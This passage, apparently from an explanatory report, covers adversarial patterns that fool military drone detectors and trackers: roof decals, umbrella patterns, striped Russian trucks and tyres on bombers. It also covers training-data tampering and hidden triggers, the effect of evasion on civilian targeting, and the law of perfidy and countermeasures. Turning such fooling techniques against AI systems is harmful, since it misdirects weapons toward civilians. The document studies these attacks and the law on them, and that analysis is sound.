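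The decal fails more often at greater heights because the camera captures less of its detail. A typical vehicle in the simulation covered about 5,500 pixels at 20 metres and 700 at 60. Viewing angle also mattered. Across all heights, the decal succeeded in 29 per cent of views within 10 degrees of vertical, 4 per cent between 40 and 50 degrees, and none beyond 60. Time of day made less difference, with success rates between 11 and 17 per cent. An attack drone often approaches at a slant, so it may see little of a roof until very late.

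Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it, scaling the distances to match the simulation. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights and worked only once, at a distance equivalent to a height below that range. With only 21 trials within the range, the true success rate there could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the printed decal worked at the simulation's comparable rate of 12.1 per cent, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is discouraging for the attacker but doesn't show that printing ruined the decal.

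In the simulation, restricting the pattern to printable colours made it more effective against three of the models and less effective against others, even though the colours the printer could reproduce were on average 46 per cent less vivid than the ones usually assumed in such work. Distance and angle had a clearer effect.

Covering the whole vehicle may work better than a decal. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a 1:18 scale vehicle wrapped in a computed pattern, at various angles and distances, and reports physical success rates of 66, 73 and 71 per cent against three groups of AI models. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes. Both this test and the one by Shrestha and colleagues used miniature vehicles, which don't collect mud or throw up dust.

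Bad weather complicates all these comparisons because it hampers the recogniser even when no one is trying to deceive it. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in lighting to pictures of unaltered cars, their detector's average precision fell from 56 to 34. An army that sees drones miss its painted trucks in fog could easily conclude that the paint was responsible.

### Deceiving a drone that has already locked on

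Many drones in Ukraine only follow a target that a pilot has already picked, using a stored image of it. That image includes any stripes the target had when the pilot picked it, so unfamiliar paint gives no obvious protection during tracking.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) studied drones that follow a person at a constant distance. The drone's tracking software draws a box around the person in the camera image, and the drone moves to keep that box the same size. Patterns printed on umbrellas made the software shrink the box. The drone then responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer.

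In trials with full access to four tracking programs, Xie and colleagues reported that the drone came within nine metres every time. However, they carried the drone by hand for safety and started 6 to 12 metres away, so some trials began inside the nine-metre limit. The drone always came within half a metre with an improved type of pattern, which they tested on two of the programs, and never did with the basic type.

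They also made ten flights with each of three consumer drones whose software they could not inspect. A DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting 12 metres away, came within nine metres on six flights and within six metres on three, but never crashed. Two smaller drones, which normally follow at about two metres, crashed on six and eight of their ten flights. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these products. That fits the tests on recorded video, in which the improved patterns averaged 54 per cent on a measure of success against the program they were designed for and 4 per cent against the others. The basic patterns averaged 34 per cent and 13 per cent.

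These drones were following people at close range to film them. An attack drone already flies toward its target, so pulling it closer would be pointless. The experiment is more relevant to surveillance drones. It is also evidence that tracking software has weaknesses separate from those of a detector.

### The striped trucks

The trucks appeared while Ukraine was stepping up drone attacks on Russian supplies up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones it used was the Hornet, an American polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, its software can flag possible targets, and once an operator has selected one, the drone attacks it without further guidance. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets on its own. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, said a human always authorises the strike.

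In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified two patterns on Ural and Kamaz trucks, one of roughly straight stripes and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels. The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised bold geometric patterns for ships. These were meant to make it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed, which they needed to aim a torpedo, though the crew could still see that it was a ship. The paint on the trucks is supposed to interfere with recognition itself.

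Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint might work better than many people realised, because it pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". De Cubber agreed that it would affect a detector whose training pictures lacked such patterns. But Humphreys also pointed out that a person can easily see through the disguise, so the stripes could help only if software searches first. An operator who supervises several drones and relies on software to flag vehicles may never look at a truck that it doesn't flag, but the stripes will attract his attention if he is watching the road himself.

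How well the paint works also depends on the type of camera. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), first published by France 24, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, said that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. If a drone relies mainly on heat, she said, the paint would offer "very little protection". Nick Reynolds, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, wanted to know how the drones combine the two kinds of picture and whether the paint also reduces the heat a truck gives off.

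Any one paint pattern should work only briefly. Humphreys expected Ukraine to need thousands of pictures of striped vehicles to retrain a classifier, after which Russia could change the paint and Ukraine would have to retrain it again. Newdick noted that, after retraining, the stripes might even make vehicles easier to recognize, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

A new coat of paint costs less than a new set of training pictures, which gives Russia some advantage in this cycle. But Russia can't see when Ukraine has updated its software, and may find out only by losing trucks. Russia also helped Ukraine by letting photographs of the new paint circulate on Telegram within days. A Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but gave no details.

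Neither side has published figures on whether the paint works. One of the Russian bloggers who reported it thought it unlikely to affect modern software and said that only combat would show whether it worked. The Radionavigation Lab's July note repeated the reasoning about training data without adding results. A useful test would compare how often the same type of drone hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads over the same period. Without that comparison, the loss or survival of a single striped truck proves little.

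The closest available evidence on unfamiliar paint comes from the control patterns in the laboratory studies, which nobody designed to deceive a particular model. In Woo and Lee's tests on a screen, a random pattern on the roof lowered the old detector's average precision from 56 to 20, while the computed pattern lowered it to 6. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, an ordinary decal made four detectors miss only 1 to 5 per cent of the vehicles they had previously found. So unfamiliar paint might have a large effect or almost none, depending on the recogniser and how much of the vehicle the paint covers.

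### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed old tyres laid across the wings and bodies of bombers. The publication The War Zone suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones with image-matching seekers. Such a seeker compares the view from its camera with a stored picture of the target, so it depends on the target still looking like that picture when the weapon arrives.

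In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion of AI and data that with tyres on top of the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of the theory. Her remark is good evidence that American specialists took the problem seriously, but she was giving an example of how such models fail and didn't say that any weapon had missed a bomber because of the tyres.

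A parked bomber is easier to disguise than a truck because the attacker sees it mostly from above, against plain concrete, and the ground crew can rearrange the tyres at any time. But the aircraft also stays put long enough for a satellite to photograph its new appearance, which helps the attacker. A seeker that matches images might need only an updated reference picture, while a trained classifier would need many examples. According to Newdick, Moore also warned that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on such problems and gain very little once the pattern changed.

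### The cost of keeping a recogniser narrow

An army wouldn't want to solve the problem by teaching the recogniser to accept anything roughly shaped like a truck, De Cubber told RFE/RL. A recogniser trained on pictures of military buses might then pick out school buses as well. To prevent that, engineers have to limit the recogniser to vehicles that closely resemble its examples, so it can miss a military bus whose appearance has changed.

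In an invented example, a recogniser looking for military buses gives a plain one a score of 0.95, a school bus 0.65 and a striped military bus 0.60. With a threshold of 0.7, it spares the school bus but misses the striped one. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 catches the striped bus but also makes the school bus a target. No threshold can catch the striped bus and spare the school bus, because the paint has made the military bus look less military than the school bus. The operator needs to look for a different feature or train the system on pictures of striped buses. But Marijan warned that a system trained too hard on one pattern may flag a civilian vehicle with a similar logo.

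A broader recogniser isn't necessarily harder to fool. Shrestha and colleagues tested CLIPSeg, a general model that searches a picture for whatever the user describes in words. When they searched for "a car", an ordinary decal on the roof made the model miss a third of the vehicles it had found before, and one of their computed patterns raised that to 56 per cent. Fang and colleagues tested general-purpose models that handle both text and pictures, and the models' accuracy in detecting whether a vehicle was present in aerial pictures fell from 96 per cent to about 11. An army that replaced a narrow recogniser with a broad one could endanger more civilians and still miss disguised trucks.

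Thermal cameras involve the same trade-off. They can detect a truck's warm engine whatever colour the truck is painted, but a school bus has a warm engine too. On the roads behind the Russian front, which civilian and military vehicles share, colour and markings may be the main differences between an army truck and a civilian one of the same make.

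## What evasion does to civilians, and who is responsible in law

When fighters stop showing the signs that a drone operator looks for, civilians who happen to show those signs are still flagged. Evasion therefore raises the share of civilians among the people flagged, even if the operator doesn't change its criteria. It also gives the operator a reason to loosen the criteria, which adds more civilians. If the operator kills some of these civilians, its opponent may have helped to cause the deaths, and lawyers disagree about when that makes the opponent responsible.

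### How evasion changes who is flagged

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 people, 100 are fighters. The operator's rule flags 80 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the 9,900 civilians. The fighters then adapt, and the rule flags only 20 per cent of them. The operator responds with a looser rule that flags 60 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians.

| Situation | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share who are fighters |
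|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Fighters evade, same rule | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| Fighters evade, looser rule | 60 | 495 | 11% |

Loosening the rule adds 40 fighters and 396 civilians, about ten civilians for each extra fighter. Even then, the operator finds fewer fighters than before they began to evade.

The operator can't see this table, because it doesn't know who is a fighter. It sees only a list of names, which shrinks from 179 to 119 when the fighters adapt and grows to 555 when the operator loosens the rule. A commander under pressure for more targets, as in the officers' accounts of Lavender, could mistake that growth for a recovery in the number of fighters identified.

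Evasion can also put civilians on the list directly. Suppose 60 fighters escape the original rule by passing their phones to 60 civilians whom it would not otherwise have flagged. The rule now flags 20 fighters and 159 civilians. Only 11 per cent of the names on the list belong to fighters, but there are still 179 names, so the operator cannot tell from the list's length that anything has changed.

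People tend to trust such lists too much because they forget how rare real targets are. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes the same mistake in detecting damage to structures.

### From flagged to struck

A flag doesn't have to lead to a strike. The operator still has to find the person, and may re-examine the evidence or hold fire because of bystanders. Suppose a second check, based on separate evidence, approves 90 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians. After evasion, the original rule followed by this check leaves 18 fighters and about 10 civilians flagged, while the looser rule leaves 54 fighters and about 50 civilians. So a good check clears most of the civilians, but it can't restore fighters the first rule missed, and the operator is still tempted to loosen that rule.

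The check works this well only if it uses evidence separate from what caused the flag. An analyst who looks again at the same phone records will see the same suspicious pattern. If he approves 60 per cent of the flagged civilians instead of 10, the looser rule leaves 54 fighters and 297 civilians. Officers reportedly checked whether the targets Lavender identified were male, which was separate evidence but a weak test. If all the fighters in the example and half of the flagged civilians are men, that test would leave 60 fighters and about 248 civilians.

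Officers may also defer to the software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, says that officers in a fast-moving battle may rely too much on a machine that promises greater accuracy, and that most have little technical training in how AI fails. It also says that researchers have not tested this problem enough for military systems.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), the legal scholar Renato Wolf argues that armies should take precautions against error at every stage of targeting, starting well before a name reaches the person who approves the strike. The army first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, how to sort individuals into that class and which features to use. It then classifies each person, and finally identifies and locates the ones it has selected.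 Evasion makes the choice of features especially important. An officer reading a single file can't tell that fighters have stopped showing a feature and that it now picks out mostly civilians, so someone has to review the results as a whole.

Mistakes made early can also kill people who were never on the list. Wolf gives the example of "Where's Daddy?", a reported Israeli program that allegedly tracked people on the target list and alerted operators when they reached home. If a man is on the list by mistake, a strike on his house may kill his family too. The figures in the worked example include only the people flagged, not those around them.

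### Hiding, imitating civilians and making civilians look like targets

A fighter who hides indoors or covers a truck with a net is harder for the operator to find, but this doesn't make any particular civilian look more suspicious.

If fighters travel in ambulances or dress as farmers, drone operators learn that an ambulance or a farmer's clothes are poor evidence that someone is a civilian. They may then give those signs less weight when they see a real ambulance or farmer.

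An armed force can also make civilians look like targets. The clearest examples are hypothetical. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, imagines a force that makes an enemy's autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that the weapon fires at shoppers instead of at the force's own soldiers.

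*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) describes a second hypothetical case. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with automatic sentry guns. One Friday the guns kill dozens of people on their way home from the market, all carrying turtle figurines that a vendor had handed out that morning. Alpha's enemy, Beta, had printed the figurines with a pattern that the guns' software mistook for a rifle. The public outcry forces Alpha to withdraw all its guns, as Beta intended.

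Kwik based the figurine on the MIT researchers' toy turtle, and he thinks the massacre could happen with current technology. It would be harder than the story implies, because Beta would need access to Alpha's software or a good substitute. Kwik also notes that making a system give one particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer.

A force may also divert fire towards civilians without wanting them to die. Kwik's historical example is British deception in the Second World War, when false intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. He presumes the British wanted to draw the bombs away from the military targets Germany meant to hit, not to destroy English homes.

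### Ruses, perfidy and human shields

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers international armed conflicts. The United States and Israel have not joined it, and many campaigns that used drones were against armed groups, not states. But some of its rules probably bind everyone as customary law. Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is likely one of them, in both international and non-international conflicts.

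The treaty requires both sides to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. It allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, if they mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule or abusing the protection the law gives. Stripes on an army truck seem to count as a ruse. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, suggests in *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that such patterns can be thought of simply as camouflage.

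The law forbids the kind of deception called perfidy. A fighter commits perfidy if he leads an enemy to believe that the law protects him, intends to betray that belief, and kills, injures or captures someone by doing so. The treaty's examples include pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. A militant who dresses as a farmer, walks up to a checkpoint and shoots the guards has committed perfidy. If he wears the disguise only to get home alive, he falls outside the central prohibition because he has not used it to kill, injure or capture anyone.

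A fighter who evades drones may break the law in doing so. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and during the operations that prepare for it. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they must at least carry their weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. Improper use of the red cross is also illegal, even if no one is hurt.

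The rule on human shields forbids using civilians' presence or movements to protect military targets from attack. It covers a commander who orders families to stay beside an arms depot, but not automatically a fighter who sleeps in a village because he lives there. Whatever its motive, each side must also avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas, as far as is feasible.

It is less clear whether deceiving software counts as human shielding. An armed force might make an enemy's system detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound when nobody is there, so that the system cancels the strike. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because the force has put no civilian in danger, though he accepts that others could reasonably disagree. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that people are living next to an arms depot. The trick could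 still endanger civilians later, because an operator that has lost several targets to false detections may be slower to trust its system when it detects real civilians.

### Perfidy against a machine

The treaty defines perfidy by what an enemy believes, and software has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, writing that a machine just executes its programming. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator saw the machine's false label and called off a strike because of it.

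He also considered whether deceivers know why their deception works. Soldiers might discover that an enemy's drones ignore anyone wearing certain sunglasses, but they can't see whether the software is labelling the wearers as Red Cross staff or just failing to label them as soldiers. It is therefore hard to show that the soldiers meant to abuse the Red Cross's protection.

Kwik has since taken a broader view. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which he wrote with White and Dora Velenczei of Monash University, imagines a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes. The enemy's surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, so the enemy's weapons hold fire. The convoy then releases attack drones, which kill people. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that this is perfidy under existing law. They think it is enough that the false signal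 made the system treat the convoy as the law requires for a protected one, and that the deceiver planned to exploit this.

Their best argument is that if the law allowed enemies to fake signs of protection, armies would have a reason to build systems that ignored those signs, and real ambulances would be less safe. This is because the more reliably an army's system respects the signs, the easier it is for an enemy to exploit, which they call the "compliance paradox".

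William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, has pointed out that AI doesn't feel empathy for a wounded soldier, which might make it harder to deceive in this way than a person. White, Kwik and Velenczei reply that AI's consistency is a weakness, because an opponent can probe a system that always follows the same rule and work out how to trigger it.

This reading fits the purpose of the ban better than its wording, which refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something. It is also narrow, because it covers only deliberate deception that ends in human harm, and the intent to betray remains decisive. Soldiers who know only that their sunglasses work would probably still fall outside it.

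### When a countermeasure becomes an attack

None of these rules fully settles who is responsible for the deaths in the turtle story. Responsibility depends on who carried out the "attack", which the treaty defines as an act of violence against the adversary. An attacker must verify the target, take feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, and refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A force that only takes a countermeasure has lighter duties. It must take constant care to spare civilians, but it need not weigh their expected deaths against its own advantage.

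The party that fires is usually considered the attacker, even if misdirection by its opponent makes the bomb miss. But Kwik worries that when neither side has full control, the operator can blame its opponent's hidden pattern, the opponent can say that it never fired, and neither will take the precautions that an attacker owes to civilians.

Lawyers already accept that a cyber operation can be an attack because of its effects, even though computer code isn't violent in itself. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if the people behind it could reasonably expect it to cause injury, death or damage. Kwik applies the same test to countermeasures against AI, so using a figurine, which isn't violent in itself either, could be an attack if it met that test.

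Kwik contrasts this with the 2020 *Oslo Manual*, another expert study, which deals more directly with interference in an enemy's weapons. Under it, anyone who takes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the degree and for as long as they control it. Someone with partial control also becomes responsible if they direct the weapon at a target of their choice, or if they intend it to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately. But if they merely foresee that their interference will make it strike indiscriminately, the attacker's duties stay with the operator. Kwik thinks this leaves a gap, because only the opponent knows of the danger in time. The pattern may be invisible to people, so even a careful operator may not discover it until the weapon has fired.

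Kwik sorts countermeasures by what their users want and can foresee. He uses "false positive" more broadly than usual, to include the operator's own troops and objects such as trees.

| What the author wants the system to do | Kwik's name for it | Is it an attack by the author? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Military false positive | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Civilian false positive | Yes |
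| Waste its fire on anything else | Agnostic false positive | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the author's forces | False negative | Usually not |
| Make errors of any kind | Random drop | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

The turtle story is a civilian false positive because Beta wanted the guns to shoot townspeople. Handing out the figurines was therefore itself an attack on civilians, which the treaty forbids outright. The handbag case could be a civilian or an agnostic false positive. It is civilian if the force wants shoppers to die, in which case the force is attacking them. It is agnostic if the force doesn't care what the weapon hits as long as its own soldiers are safe. The *Oslo Manual* would then probably leave the attacker's duties with the operator, but Kwik would give them to the force that designed the pattern, because anyone can foresee the harm to civilians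 near a busy market.

A countermeasure can be legal even when it makes the side using it the attacker. If Beta had made Alpha's guns fire on Alpha's own soldiers, Beta would have been attacking lawful targets. But it would still have had to consider nearby civilians, for example by triggering the error only when few people were in the street.

It is harder to judge whether harm was foreseeable when it comes long after the act that caused it. Suppose a force tampers with the training data of an enemy system to make it more aggressive, a month before the enemy plans to use it. Kwik thinks the harm is too uncertain for the tampering to count as an attack, because it depends on where and how the enemy uses the system. A hidden trigger is different, because the force that plants it chooses when and where the system fails. Kwik also admits that his method is hard to apply to interference with a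 decentralised drone swarm, because neither side may be able to predict how the swarm will behave. If a force corrupts software that only advises an officer, the officer's decision comes between the tampering and the harm, which raises the question of whether it was reasonable to follow the advice.

White points to a bigger gap in the law of war. Most data tampering happens before a war, when that law doesn't apply, and the law still doesn't cover it if it causes harm after fighting starts. He thinks tampering during hostilities may count as an attack if whoever does it can reasonably expect injury or damage.

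Kwik puts hiding in the false-negative group and usually doesn't treat it as an attack, because it makes the enemy's system less violent. Some lawyers would call hiding an attack if it damaged the enemy's military capacity badly enough, but even then the people hiding would have little civilian harm to weigh. In the worked example, however, hiding led indirectly to the largest increase in flagged civilians. The fighters could perhaps have predicted that the operator would loosen its rule in response, but the operator could have chosen differently. Under Kwik's approach, the fighters would therefore hardly count as the attackers of the 396 additional civilians flagged.

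A painted truck on a shared road is a harder case. If a drone's software overlooks the truck and the drone flies on, the paint has only hidden a lawful target. But if the truck's owners know that the drone will then target the next vehicle it recognises, and that most of the other vehicles are civilian, they can foresee the harm to civilians. Under Kwik's test, painting the truck would then probably count as an attack.

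### Boothby's parry and its critics

Boothby proposed a narrower test before Kwik wrote his article. In Boothby's terms, a defender "parries" when he deflects violence from its intended object without choosing a new one. He hasn't taken over the weapon to use as his own, so he doesn't take on the attacker's duties. Boothby's test depends on what the defender wants, whereas Kwik's depends mainly on what he knows. The two tests often give the same result in practice, because a defender who merely deflects a weapon may have no idea where it will land.

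The two tests give different answers when the defender has a good idea of the likely harm. Maxime Nijs, a doctoral researcher at Ghent University, examines a hypothetical case of this kind in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026). Beta sends satellite-guided attack drones against Alpha's military headquarters. Alpha jams their navigation, and one drone hits a nearby apartment building and kills several civilians. Nijs concludes that the jamming was an attack because Alpha could expect some of the drones to crash, and the accepted definition of an attack includes foreseeable harm to people or objects, whether or not they were the intended target. He finds Boothby's parry hard to reconcile with that definition.

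According to Nijs, Alpha attacked the drones, which are lawful targets, rather than its own civilians, and the deaths in the apartment building were incidental. Alpha would have broken the law if it expected civilian harm that was excessive compared with the benefit of stopping the drones. It would also have had to consider shooting the drones down instead, if that was feasible and likely to harm fewer civilians.

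Nijs argues that because the jamming is Alpha's attack, Beta need not count the civilians whom the jamming may kill when it weighs its own strike. He compares this with debris from drones that Alpha shoots down. But Beta chose to send explosives towards a city, and it may know that the city's defenders will jam them. If Beta can leave those deaths out, calling Alpha an attacker moves part of the duty from Beta to Alpha, when the aim was to give civilians more protection. Nijs limits this shift by requiring Beta to make its weapons as resistant to known interference as is feasible, and he adds that failing to do so might make Beta's own strike indiscriminate.

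Boothby returned to the subject in August 2026 with *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, a short article welcoming a new research project by Kwik. He saw a strong argument that a defender becomes the attacker by taking complete control of a weapon and using it to cause harm. He still thought it might be difficult to call it an attack if the defender only deflects the weapon without aiming it at anything else. He expected many cases in between to be hard to classify and hoped that Kwik's project would bring some clarity. He called these thoughts "distinctly preliminary musings" and didn't address the argument about foreseeable harm.

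Kwik and Nijs are more convincing when the defender can predict roughly whom the weapon will hit, because the defender can then protect those people. Boothby's view is stronger when the defender has a few seconds to stop a missile and no idea where it will fall. Few people would expect the defender to let it hit, and the side that launched it had more time to consider the risk.

It may also matter whose civilians are in danger. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) argues that sending a missile back towards the enemy is an attack. It treats redirecting a missile onto people under the defender's own control as a separate problem that also involves human rights law.

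A dispute over Ukrainian drones that entered the Baltic states' airspace has raised similar questions about states. Just Security, an online law journal, considered whether Russia was responsible. It argued that the drones' nationality was legally irrelevant and that Russia's intent would matter only if the particular rule required it. That analysis concerns a state's responsibility towards other states, not an attacker's duties towards civilians, but it also rejects the idea that only a weapon's owner can be responsible for where it goes.

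### Why the operator's duties remain

Even if Beta is an attacker, Alpha still has its own duties, because under the treaty one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians. Suppose a commander uses a family as human shields by forcing them to stay beside an arms depot. If his crime allowed the enemy to ignore their deaths, the family would lose their protection because of someone else's violation. Kwik applies the same principle to deception, so an operator must still try to keep its system reliable and reduce the danger to civilians when its opponent cheats.

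The operator must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the operator must treat that person as one. The treaty sets no threshold for how likely it must be that a person is a fighter. But in the worked example, most of the people flagged were civilians even before the fighters adapted, so a flag alone could never have been enough. If the operator learns that its opponents have stopped showing the signs its rule relies on, it has even more reason to check, and no legal excuse for accepting weaker evidence because better evidence is harder to find.

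These duties don't require perfect results. Nijs notes that an attacker's compliance with the law depends on what it could reasonably assess beforehand, not on what the weapon eventually hits. Kwik likewise limits the operator's responsibility to countermeasures it could foresee and identify. An operator that took every feasible precaution may therefore have broken no rule when its guns fired on people carrying figurines. If the opponent wasn't an attacker, no one had to weigh the danger to those people before they died, and this is the gap Kwik wants to close.

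After a strike, it may be impossible to prove what the opponent knew or intended. Kwik accepts this and says his framework mainly helps forces that want to obey the law and need to know what it requires. Technical evidence can sometimes help, such as a hidden trigger that works only at a chosen moment, which suggests that its author wanted the result. But the opponent can quickly remove a physical pattern, and often only the operator can examine the system that fired. Kwik therefore urges operators to keep proper records and investigate after each use. An operator has an interest in blaming its opponent, so outsiders would need to see those records to trust its account.

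## Hiding, changing or randomising the criteria

An operator that expects its opponents to study its criteria can keep them secret, change them often or apply them partly at random. Secrecy is the usual choice, because a fighter who doesn't know the rule can't easily exploit its gaps. But hiding the rule also makes it harder for the operator to predict how people will behave, and some computer scientists have argued that this disadvantage can outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

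### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied the problem using the example of a bank. The bank designs a rule for approving loans that should hold up even if applicants adjust their finances to pass it, and then keeps the rule secret. Each applicant sees how the bank treated some other people, guesses the rule from those cases and adjusts to the guess. The price of opacity is

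(error rate when people respond to their guess) − (error rate when they respond to the actual rule).

If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

Ghalme and colleagues measured how much accuracy a bank loses by keeping its criteria secret, using data from 20,222 loan requests to the lending website Prosper. Secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had only a few cases to learn from, and still by about 4 when they had 4,096 each. On artificial data the loss started at about 50 points and levelled off at about 30, even though the applicants' guesses were almost exactly right by then. Small errors matter so much because people who adjust do only just enough to pass, so many end up close enough to the cutoff that a slightly wrong guess makes them fail.

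People who know a bank's lending rule will meet it whenever doing so is worth the effort, so hiding the rule can only turn approvals into refusals. This hurts the bank if the people refused as a result would have repaid, and helps it if they wouldn't have. With a drone operator's rule, a person passes by not being flagged, and the harm from secrecy depends on whether the people who fail to adjust are fighters or civilians.

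The earlier example can produce either result. Its rule gave sign A a weight of 3 and signs B and C a weight of 2 each. Suppose one fighter shows all three signs, one civilian shows B and C, and the fighter drops only B if he has to guess.

| Threshold | Both know the rule | Neither knows the rule | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fighter drops B and C and escapes; civilian not flagged | Fighter flagged; civilian not flagged | One mistake fewer |
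| 3 | Fighter flagged; civilian drops B and escapes | Both flagged | One mistake more |

If only fighters adjust, keeping the rule secret can never increase errors, because the only extra people it catches are fighters. War is closer to that case than lending is, so the loan figures are a poor guide to war. Publishing the strict rule wouldn't help civilians who can't change their habits, so an operator would do better to avoid rules that work only if civilians adjust.

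### When people respond to old rules

The bank in that study used one rule throughout. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, considered a decision-maker that updates its rule as it learns. People arrive one at a time, and each can change his appearance in a limited number of ways. The decision-maker classifies him by the changed appearance and then learns his true class. If the current rule is secret, people respond to a weighted average of past rules.

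The result depends on two numbers. The first, γ (gamma), is between 0 and 1. People give each rule γ times as much weight as the one that replaced it, so a higher γ means they forget more slowly. The second, k_in, is the largest number of starting appearances that can lead to the same final appearance, including that appearance itself.

Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1−γ) in some situations and roughly k_in in others. The first factor is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

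The first factor arises because people remember old rules. They keep aiming at them even after the decision-maker has found the right one, and the mistakes continue until they forget. The second arises from disguises that don't work. Someone who knows the rule and can't pass it has no reason to change his appearance, so the decision-maker sees what he is really like and can learn from any mistake. If the rule is secret, he may change his appearance anyway, and the decision-maker then sees one that up to k_in kinds of people could have adopted.

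Fighters respond to past rules, as the model assumes, though they see only the strikes and not the rules. But their mistakes have different consequences. In the model, an undeserving person can't pass the right rule whatever he tries, so once that rule is in use, the only remaining mistakes are refusals of deserving people. The equivalent in war would be a civilian who tries to look harmless by last year's standard and is flagged under this year's. A fighter who makes the same error is also flagged, but the operator would count that as a success.

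The assumption that the decision-maker learns the truth each time fails almost completely in war. A drone operator often can't establish whom it has killed, and it learns very little about the people it passed over. The reported American practice of counting all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants made the truth harder still to establish. Such an operator can't correct its rule as the model's decision-maker does, so its mistakes may continue whether the rule is public or secret.

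The proof also covers only the worst case. It assumes that a perfect rule exists and that the decision-maker never chooses at random. It is therefore weak evidence for publishing the signs a drone crew looks for, but it gives an operator good reason to doubt its reading of people's behaviour when they are responding to rules the operator has already dropped.

### What the United States has published

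Most calls to publish the criteria have come from people concerned with accountability. In the United States, they have had to sue for nearly everything they have obtained.

President Obama's rules for strikes away from recognised battlefields date from May 2013. The government released them in August 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Freedom of Information Act and a federal court ordered disclosure, according to DW's *US drone policy disclosed*. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required "near certainty" that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The rules allowed lethal force against a person only if capture wasn't feasible and he posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans.

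President Trump replaced these rules in 2017. President Biden had already suspended Trump's rules when lawsuits by the ACLU and the New York Times forced the release of a redacted copy in 2021. Biden issued his own rules in October 2022, and the government partly declassified them in June 2023. Kokotakis (2023) explained in *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* that Biden's rules tightened the conditions for strikes everywhere except Iraq and Syria.

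On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's rules and reinstated his own from 2017. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (February 2026) identifies the 2017 rules as the framework for direct action since then. Parts of the rules in force in 2026 have therefore been available to anyone, including potential targets, for five years.

Governments can also change their criteria without publishing the text. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and widened the range of people they could attack. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* described the directive, citing anonymous officials, and Hegseth confirmed the story by posting it with the word "Correct."

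The latest dispute concerns lethal strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. Hegseth ordered them in August 2025, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The Justice Department wrote a secret memo on their legal basis three days after the first strike. By 30 September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026).

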